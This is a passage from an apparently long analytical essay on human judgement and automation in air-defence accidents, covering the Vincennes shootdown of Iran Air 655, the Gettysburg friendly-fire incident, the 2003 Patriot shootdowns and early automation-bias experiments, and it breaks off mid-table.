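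Such a setting exists mainly for speed. Many of the short-range naval and land systems that Bode and Watts catalogued take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. The Vincennes had two short-range guns for last-ditch defence. On the morning it shot down an airliner, one was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" order in place. The long-range missiles required the captain to turn a key and an operator to press a button marked "firing authorize", so the ship had more than one human in the loop.

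### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:47 UTC, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), combines the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony to build a timeline. The altitudes in this table come from the tapes, and the ranges are in nautical miles.

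| Time (UTC) | Range | Recorded altitude | On board the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 ft | Several operators follow the new track |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its superiors it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 ft | The captain decides to wait |
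| 06:53 | 15 | about 11,000 ft | Reports that the aircraft is descending reach the captain soon afterwards |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |

The earlier formula for decision time helps to explain why the captain had so little of it. Between detection and firing, the aircraft covered 37 miles in seven minutes, an average of about 5.3 miles a minute. The computers' processing took hardly any of that time. Time was short because the airport was only 47 miles from the ship, so the radar could only detect the aircraft at close range. An aircraft approaching over open sea at 380 knots and detected at 200 miles would have taken half an hour to come within 10 miles.

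Captain Will Rogers had less than the full seven minutes. According to Fogarty, he decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat. Most of his attention was on the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship turned violently at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. General George Crist, the regional commander who reviewed the report, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

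Rogers's air defence adviser wanted to engage the aircraft at 20 miles, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. An Iranian fighter could launch a Maverick missile from up to 13 miles away, so by waiting until 10 miles he accepted some risk to his ship.

### A code from the wrong place

An aircraft's transponder can answer IFF queries in several modes. Mode II is for military aircraft, while both military and civil aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 answered in Mode III with the code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit it, and the ship's main computer attached that code to the aircraft's track.

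The identification supervisor also had a separate box that displayed IFF replies from one chosen area. At about 06:50 he read a Mode II reply of 1100 on it, a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit, and another operator labelled the track "F-14" on a large screen.

Fogarty thought the box had probably picked up a different aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the area the box was querying moved only if somebody moved it by hand. By the end of the 90 seconds, the airliner had flown about six miles, and the box was still querying Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied. Its signal would normally have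 been too low to reach the ship, but the layers of air over the sea that day were bending radio waves along the surface.

A single reading therefore became the label "F-14", which people repeated without mentioning the code behind it. The crew had evidence against this identification. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the officers, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. Another crew member jumped up and told Rogers it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. The identification supervisor had checked an airline schedule when the track first appeared, but the flight was 27 minutes late, which made it easy to miss.

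### The track with two numbers

The aircraft's track number also changed. The Vincennes first reported the aircraft to other ships as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking it as 4131, and Aegis automatically switched to the Sides's number. Bode and Watts write that Rogers did not know about the change and that 4474 was then reassigned to an American A-6 aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen the A-6's altitude.

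Bode and Watts think this may explain why the crew believed Flight 655 was descending. This is plausible, because an aircraft landing on a carrier descends. Fogarty's timeline contains one trace of such a mix-up: at 06:52 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet. That reading alone would not have suggested a descent, and Fogarty did not adopt the explanation. But investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two closest advisers had selected on their consoles, so the mix-up remains possible.

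### An airliner that climbed while people reported it falling

Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began to call out, whenever the circuit was free, that the aircraft was descending, although the altitude on his own readout was rising. By the end he was reportedly yelling.

The air defence adviser beside Rogers also had a readout, but he passed the warnings on without looking at it. He told the investigators that he was reacting to people he had worked with and believed reliable, and that he "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers likewise trusted this officer, and did not normally use the readout himself because he thought his operators were better at reading it. The tapes recorded the correct altitude throughout, but each person in the chain had a sensible reason for not checking it.

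The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously made the evidence fit what he already believed, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". He was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would probably dive.

Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out ranges that other people heard as altitudes. The range was falling from 15 miles to 12 and then to 10, and a tense listener could easily hear "fifteen, twelve, ten" as thousands of feet.

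Memory errors probably added to the confusion. Several operators recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet before or during the launch. According to the tapes, the aircraft was at that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, while the wreckage was falling into the sea. The operators may have seen a real descent on their screens and later remembered it as happening before the shot.

These errors soon reached Washington. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was outside the normal air corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The Vincennes had reported 445 knots, which is about 512 miles an hour. The tapes showed the aircraft climbing inside its corridor at about 380 knots, or 437 miles an hour.

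### Would an automatic system have spared the airliner?

When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming men not machines* reported that he blamed the sailors for misreading radar data under the pressure of combat. Many people had expected the findings to discredit Aegis. Fogarty concluded instead that it had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in its computer.

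This suggests an argument for more automation. The computer had the right altitude, but frightened people passed on the wrong one. A computer does not get frightened, and if the captain could leave the engagement to it, nobody could garble its data.

The argument is right about the altitude, since a direct link from the tracking computer to the weapon would have prevented that mistake. But the computer's data did not include the most important fact, that the aircraft was an airliner. An operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast, before anyone saw the Mode II code. An automatic system would have had to act on that label and on whatever rule the captain had set.

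If the rule had been to fire at any assumed enemy that came within 20 miles and ignored warnings, the Vincennes would have shot down Flight 655 about a minute and a half earlier than it did. A rule to spare any climbing aircraft with a Mode III reply would have saved the passengers, but an attacker could climb and switch on a transponder too. Fogarty found that Iranian military aircraft used every IFF mode the Americans had observed and sometimes followed civil air routes.

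Deciding such a rule in advance still has advantages. A captain in port can discuss it with colleagues and try it on recorded flights without being under fire. He might well make a better choice there than Rogers could while also dealing with the gunboats. But he would have to choose before the particular aircraft appeared, and the crew would then need to notice if following the rule would mean shooting down an airliner.

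Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been "pivotal". Crowe doubted that it decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. He also thought the crew would have acted much the same without the F-14 label, since the track would have remained an assumed enemy. If he was right, perfect data transfer would not have saved the flight, and the case for automation is weaker. His view should be treated with some caution because it also supported his recommendation not to punish anyone.

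### Screens without altitude, and a crew expecting an attack

The alternative explanation puts more weight on the equipment and the crew's expectations. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to look down at the small readout, remember the number, then look again later and compare the two. This was harder for Rogers and his adviser because they were also following a gun battle on the large screens.

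After visiting a mock-up of the system, Crowe recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Fogarty recommended an option to display altitude on those screens, and asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF box follow a selected track automatically. This last change would automate a chore and leave the decision to a person. Fogarty found that Aegis worked as designed, but that does not settle whether the design was good.

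The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, after the ship's captain chose not to fire on the aircraft. The Navy then gave captains more freedom to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend.

Experience may have strengthened the expectation. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the region radioed challenges to 150 aircraft or other contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Yet about 1,775 civil flights passed through a single air traffic control centre in the area in a week. A sailor who relied on past challenges would expect a fighter, although the overall traffic made an airliner more likely.

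Once the crew believed the aircraft was a fighter, they could interpret almost any evidence to fit. Rogers counted Flight 655's failure to answer the radio as a sign of hostility, but its pilot was probably busy talking to air traffic control, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The Vincennes detected no radar signal from the plane, but this did not rule out an F-14, which can fly with its radar off. Bode and Watts argue that a track's silence should not have counted as evidence either way, since an airliner and an attacker might both ignore a warning.

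The Sides is a useful comparison because it had no Aegis. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless after considering how far it would pass from his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals and past experience. Two of his crew thought it was a regular pilgrim flight, although the officer they believed they had told did not remember hearing this. The Sides had an easier decision to make, since it was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Still, its captain's judgement shows that an officer could consider the available evidence without concluding that the aircraft was attacking.

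Bode and Watts report that some writers class the Vincennes as a case of "under-trust", in which people ignore correct information from a machine. They object that this misses how people and equipment produced the error together. They are right, and the IFF reading is the best evidence. The crew ignored the readouts that gave the correct altitude, but they had started by trusting IFF equipment that gave them another aircraft's code. Advice to trust the machine more would not have helped them decide which equipment to believe. Patriot crews in Iraq made the opposite mistake in 2003, when they accepted a wrong classification from their computer.

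Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, accepted parts of both explanations. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that he planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. He disciplined nobody, and on Crowe's advice he withdrew a letter of censure Crist had given the air defence adviser.

### TADMUS

The shooting also led the Office of Naval Research to sponsor a long research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Researchers built a laboratory version of an Aegis combat information centre from six linked workstations. They used it to run simulated missions for naval teams, including peacekeeping near a coast, where fast and ambiguous contacts could appear at short range.

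Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that even experienced decision makers were "not well served" by the systems of the day in these scenarios. This supports the explanation based on displays, because nobody was shooting at the people in the laboratory and combat panic therefore cannot account for their difficulties.

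The researchers then designed a prototype display, which Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* as a tool for commanders who face an ambiguous situation with little time, especially in coastal waters. It was meant to support two ways of thinking. An officer might recognise a familiar pattern and know what usually follows, or build an explanation from the evidence and check whether it all fits.

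The Vincennes crew went wrong on the second. They had an explanation, but nobody laid out the evidence against it. A display designed for this kind of reasoning could have put the climb, the Mode III code and the lack of radar signals beside the single Mode II reading. It would have made "F-14" look much less certain, though it would not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner.

Over the first seven years of TADMUS, researchers found that better training and better decision support each improved team performance. They spent the last two years studying the two together. The evidence on stress was weaker. In a naval experiment from this line of research, training made a significant difference to teams, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. This may be because it is difficult to frighten people in a laboratory as combat would. The programme's findings are therefore good reasons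 to improve displays and training, but they do not show how the improved teams would have behaved on the Vincennes.

### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

On 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second aircraft. The Gettysburg was escorting the carrier Harry S. Truman, whose aircraft had just carried out the group's first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. Janes reports that nobody suffered a major injury.

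The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* uses it to describe what the jet's crew saw. The jet was carrying fuel for other aircraft. When the crew saw the missile, they first assumed it was aimed at a Houthi drone or cruise missile, but then it changed course towards them. They did not know that the Gettysburg had identified their aircraft as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

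In 1988 the Vincennes's computer had good data, but its crew passed on bad data. In 2024 much of the equipment available to the Gettysburg was giving poor data to begin with. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share tracks, had noticeably degraded and kept going down. The IFF system had suffered a series of faults over several weeks that the strike group had largely left unaddressed. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* also reports limits on the cruiser's own radar and problems with the radar on the carrier's E-2D surveillance aircraft.

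The strike group also faced a real threat. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and the group had just spent several hours defending itself against drones and missiles. Friendly jets were returning to the carrier through the same airspace. A cruise missile flying at 550 knots that first appears 20 miles away arrives in a little over two minutes, so a crew that thinks it sees one has far less time than Rogers had.

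Both ships were also new to this kind of fighting. The Gettysburg had been in the region for only four days. The Vincennes had missed two exercises meant to prepare ships for the Gulf because the Navy sent it early, though Fogarty judged its training adequate. The Navy was more critical of the Gettysburg in 2025, and it criticised people who could have stopped the shot rather than a computer that fired on its own. It blamed too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not do enough to challenge a colleague who was making a mistake.

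The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials called this and the deployment's three other serious incidents preventable. In the U.S. Navy's statement, Admiral Jim Kilby, the vice chief of naval operations, concluded that the service must keep investing in its people. The Navy also said it had taken appropriate steps to hold people accountable.

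The case for automation looks much weaker for the Gettysburg than for the Vincennes. A captain could set the system to fire automatically at any fast, approaching track without a friendly IFF response. With faulty IFF and a data link that kept failing, the system might have fired on the returning jets sooner than the crew did. The crew had another source of information, because the carrier's staff knew which aircraft were returning and could be reached by voice. The crew's failure was to fire before such information changed their minds.

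According to Defense-Aerospace, the message "Stop shooting at us" soon came over a voice circuit. Word of a possible friendly-fire incident then spread up the chain of command while the ship could still launch more missiles.

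## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: when crews accepted the machine's classification

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system classified two friendly aircraft as missiles. Its crews accepted the classification, and three airmen died when the aircraft were shot down. The error started in the computer, unlike on the USS Vincennes, where people passed on a false altitude while the computer had the right one.

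According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a typical Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, where the crew works. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The Army designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft, put it into service in 1984, and began upgrading it in 1988 to intercept short-range ballistic missiles as well.

### How Patriot classifies a track

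Patriot's computer compares a track's speed, height and path with stored descriptions of different kinds of target. A ballistic missile falls very fast along a predictable curve, so the computer can work out roughly where it will land. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own transmissions, heads straight for the radar. The computer also treats the lack of an IFF reply as a sign that a track is hostile. The operator then sees a symbol on the screen showing the computer's classification of the object.

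Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which a person can influence an engagement. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers once told him that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard. Safeguard was designed to counter a nuclear attack high above North Dakota, where almost nothing friendly would be flying. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where airliners and returning bombers also fly.

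Hawley's early studies found that the software was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, so the Army's first instructions told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile left too little time for an operator to work through each step. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no Patriot shot one down. According to Hawley, the Army was very pleased with the system after the war and kept relying on the automatic mode.

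### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft, killing him and his navigator instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, reconstructs what the battery's crew saw. They were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

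The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them as soon as it started its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

Two kinds of IFF could have corrected the mistake. Mode 1, an unencrypted code, was used by every coalition aircraft in Iraq, and Mode 4 was encrypted. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, though they may not have mattered in this case,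 since a transponder without power cannot answer in any mode.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore had no wide view of the friendly aircraft around them. The inquiry thought that such a view would probably have helped them recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

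To hold fire, the crew would have had to doubt a symbol they had been trained to trust, within a minute and while apparently under attack. They only needed to wait, even if they could not identify the aircraft as a Tornado, because according to the inquiry the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real. Suppose the missile would kill ten soldiers at the battery, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill two airmen. If p is the probability that the missile is real, waiting loses 10p lives on average and firing loses 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p is one in six. By this crude estimate, a crew that thought the symbol was probably wrong could still have had good reason to fire. To justify waiting, they needed evidence that a missile was very unlikely, and the silent transponder and missing data link had removed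 most of the possible sources of that evidence.

DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found no negligence, whereas Caplin (2004), the British junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Caplin's account is more useful for preventing another accident. Transponders will sometimes fail, and this failure was fatal because the criteria were broad, the battery was isolated and the crew had learned to fire early.

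McCarthy's (2013) MIT thesis on the Tornado, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, takes a similar approach to the accident. He uses a method for finding unsafe interactions between the parts of a system and explaining why each decision seemed right to the person who made it. The crew's decision is easy to explain in those terms because they had a rule, a symbol that satisfied it and a query that received no answer.

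### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before a battery fired. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he flew an F/A-18C back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reports that he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

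The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, detected the jet and concluded that a missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

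In Hawley's account, the system reported a ballistic missile where there was none, because of interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an engagement, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that finds its target with its own seeker and destroys it by collision. The seeker searched for the missile and found White's aircraft instead.

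The two accounts do not fit together well. In the official version, the command centre ordered the launch, while in Hawley's nobody meant to fire at that moment. Hawley's version seems the better guide because he had access to the Army's investigators and explains how the mistake could happen, which Central Command's summary did not. If he is right, the second look that commanders had added set off the launch. A person still had to act before a missile could leave, but that person did not know his action would launch one.

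*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, attributes the interference to several Patriot radars standing close together and following the same aircraft. Their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, known as "ghost tracks". A working transponder might not have helped White, because neither a ghost track nor a real missile answers an IFF query.

Unlike the battery that shot down the Tornado, these units could communicate with each other, but this spread the error. Agreement between two observers is strong evidence only if they make mistakes independently. If two radars each report a false missile one time in a hundred, and do so independently, both will report one together one time in ten thousand. If the same interference affects both, they may report the same false missile nearly every time it occurs. The Patriot crews were comparing radars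 of the same type, whereas the officers who dismissed the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 had compared different kinds of sensors.

The Washington Post's report of the findings doesn't give the time available for a decision, but basic ballistics gives a rough estimate. Ignoring air resistance, a missile fired at the angle that maximizes its range R stays in the air for √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 150 km, that is about 175 seconds. If the radar detects the missile after 45 seconds, the computer needs 10 seconds, and the interceptor flies for 20 seconds to meet the missile 15 seconds before impact, people would have about 85 seconds to decide.

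In that time, the tactical director could have asked which mode the batteries were in, or whether any satellite had detected a launch. But he had little reason to ask, because crews at three separate posts were telling each other that the missile was real. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the engagement after the interceptor launched. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually said no disciplinary action was warranted.

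### Millions of chances to be wrong

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, studied Patriot's performance in the war and described three "regrettable" incidents. In the third, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he believed was an enemy missile site. *Machine Failing* adds that the battery's radar had locked on to his F-16 first, and that nobody was hurt.

The board identified three shortcomings. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Second, the air defence network did not share information as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack. Operation was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the computer. This was a poor match for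 a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

If each of the 60 batteries had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million would then have produced two or three mistakes, close to what happened. The real number of observations was smaller, but a computer that is right nearly every time can still shoot down its own side's aircraft if nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

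The amount of friendly traffic also affects how far a crew should trust the symbol on the screen. If the computer labelled one friendly sortie in ten thousand as a missile, it would produce about four false missiles over the war alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the labels would be wrong. All nine real missiles were ballistic, so the anti-radiation symbol deserved even more suspicion. A crew could hardly have known this in the first days of the war, but the people who wrote its criteria and training could have considered how much friendly traffic to expect.

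The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, as well as repairing Mode 4, improving the shared air picture and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors would have helped without requiring anything of the operator. The Tornado's crew had followed the published return procedures, but whoever wrote them had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

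### What Hawley thought had gone wrong

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence school, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory assigned the problem to Hawley's team.

The team reported that October. Hawley describes its two main findings in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The first was "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the system and override it when it was wrong. The second was "automation misuse", in which crews relied on the computer without good reason. Hawley attributes this misuse largely to the undisciplined automation and to decisions that trainers and commanders made long before the war.

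The operators are left with the difficult job of watching a system that is nearly always right, through hours in which nothing unusual happens, and noticing the one case in which it is wrong. By then they have had little practice at judging tracks themselves. They also need to understand how the computer reaches its conclusions to tell a sound classification from a bad one. Hawley therefore thinks that automation often increases the need for training. The Army had assumed the opposite, and after the 1991 war it reduced both the experience of its Patriot crews and the amount of training they received.

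The Army's investigators criticised the training as "rote drills". Drills teach a crew to respond quickly and correctly when a symbol appears. This helps when the symbol is right, but a crew that has practised only with correct symbols has had no reason to ask whether one might be wrong. The British inquiry found a similar problem. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but its training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms.

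The crews also had no honest account of how reliable the system was. According to *Machine Failing*, testers had already found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operators' training.

Hawley had described most of these dangers in a 1992 paper, but the developers and trainers he spoke to at the time were not persuaded. After the war, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley is judging events that proved him right, and he predicted only the kind of accident, not when or how often such accidents would occur. But he wrote the paper eleven years before the accidents, so the warning itself was not hindsight.

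He is most critical of the rule that such weapons must remain under "positive human control", which he says nobody ever defined clearly. He writes that people claimed to satisfy it by having "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### Better crews or better software?

*Machine Failing* agrees with much of this but is less hopeful about training, and it blames the way the Pentagon buys software. The Army wrote its requirements at the start, Raytheon built the system to meet them, and soldiers tested it at the end, when changing the design would have been slow and expensive. Hawley makes the same complaint and recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect could have changed its settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

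An earlier accident supports this view. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. The software's timing lost precision when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Engineers had already written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect anyone to leave the computer running for so long. The crew had no usable track to judge, so better judgement could not have corrected the error.

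*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference in 2003 either, because the faulty IFF left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. This goes too far for the Tornado, since the British inquiry thought that a short delay would probably have prevented the shootdown, and a crew trained to expect false alarms might have delayed. The argument is stronger for the F/A-18, where the computer displayed a missile that did not exist and an order to get ready resulted in a launch. Better training might have taught the director that "ready" would cause a launch, but a safer design would not have relied on him to remember that.

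### The case for the automatic mode

This does not mean that crews should always have decided for themselves. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles hurt anyone or damaged coalition property. The one Scud that Patriot failed to stop at Dhahran had killed more than nine times as many people as the two Patriot mistakes of 2003.

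Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokeswoman who said that Patriot did not engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. That judgement depends on quickly calculating the impact point, which a person could not do by eye.

Sceptics thought the successes had been fairly easy. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information points out that Iraq fired no Scuds, that the slower missiles it did fire were easier to hit, and that Patriot failed against low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board conceded that the ballistic missiles were slow and did not break up in flight as Scuds had. But it replied that they were still somewhat demanding targets because of their short range and the wish to destroy possible chemical warheads at high altitude.

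The best argument for automation is that many missiles might arrive at once. If ten arrived together, the 85 seconds in the earlier example would leave less than nine seconds for each. Hawley, despite his criticism, says that a highly automated defence is clearly necessary in such a case, and that operators who distrust the computer too much could be overwhelmed. But Iraq did not attack this way. Patriot engaged nine missiles in thirty days, so crews could have given each one all the time its flight allowed. The automatic mode prepared them for a mass attack but increased the risk to the many friendly aircraft that flew every day.

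As a middle course, the Army could have allowed automatic fire against ballistic missiles during a heavy attack and required a person's consent at other times, or for tracks that looked like anti-radiation missiles. Neither rule would have prevented every error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire, so requiring their consent would have changed nothing unless they also had better information or were more willing to wait.

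### What the Army changed

The first change came after White's death, when the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can obtain permission. There turned out to be no more missiles to shoot down. As of 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

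The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. When it is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. This solves the problem in the F/A-18 case, because making a launcher ready no longer causes it to fire. Weapon Safe would not have saved the Tornado if the battery's crew had consented to the engagement.

Hawley also wanted crews with real expertise. His team tried a course in which experienced operators coached soldiers through deliberate practice on difficult cases. The results were good, and the Army made the extra training equipment available to units, but it did not adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important. Patriot operators also kept moving to other posts before they had mastered the job, which he thinks takes several years of full-time work.

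By 2017, he reported, the Army accepted that the system was sometimes wrong. Instructors taught crews to question a classification, and exercises included cases like those of 2003. Training was not much longer, though, and the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events were unscripted. Several years earlier, the Pentagon's director of operational testing had warned that Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Because the tests used new software and the Army's own crews, they are better evidence of a continuing problem than the two accidents alone.

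Early reports do not establish that a more recent friendly-fire incident was another Patriot error. On 2 March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E aircraft over Kuwait during an Iranian missile and drone attack. All six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion* relays a different account from the Wall Street Journal, whose anonymous sources said that a Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 had misidentified the jets and fired on them. It also cites the editor of The War Zone, who thought the damage and the crews' survival pointed to smaller missiles than Patriot's. If the pilot did fire, the mistake was not made at a Patriot console.

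## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

The Patriot accidents of 2003 show that a trained crew can accept a wrong classification, but not how often crews do so, because nobody investigates when an operator notices a mistake and holds fire. In an experiment, researchers choose when the machine will be wrong, so they can count how many people notice.

These experiments test for two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes it as a preference for human judgement after seeing an algorithm make errors,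 even when the algorithm does better than people on average.

### Missed alerts and wrong instructions

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flying task with a computer aid and people who did it without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds if the student didn't respond.

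Half the students also had an aid that alerted them to these events and gave instructions. Across 100 events, it gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. Students could therefore catch every mistake by checking the gauges and map.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
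|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
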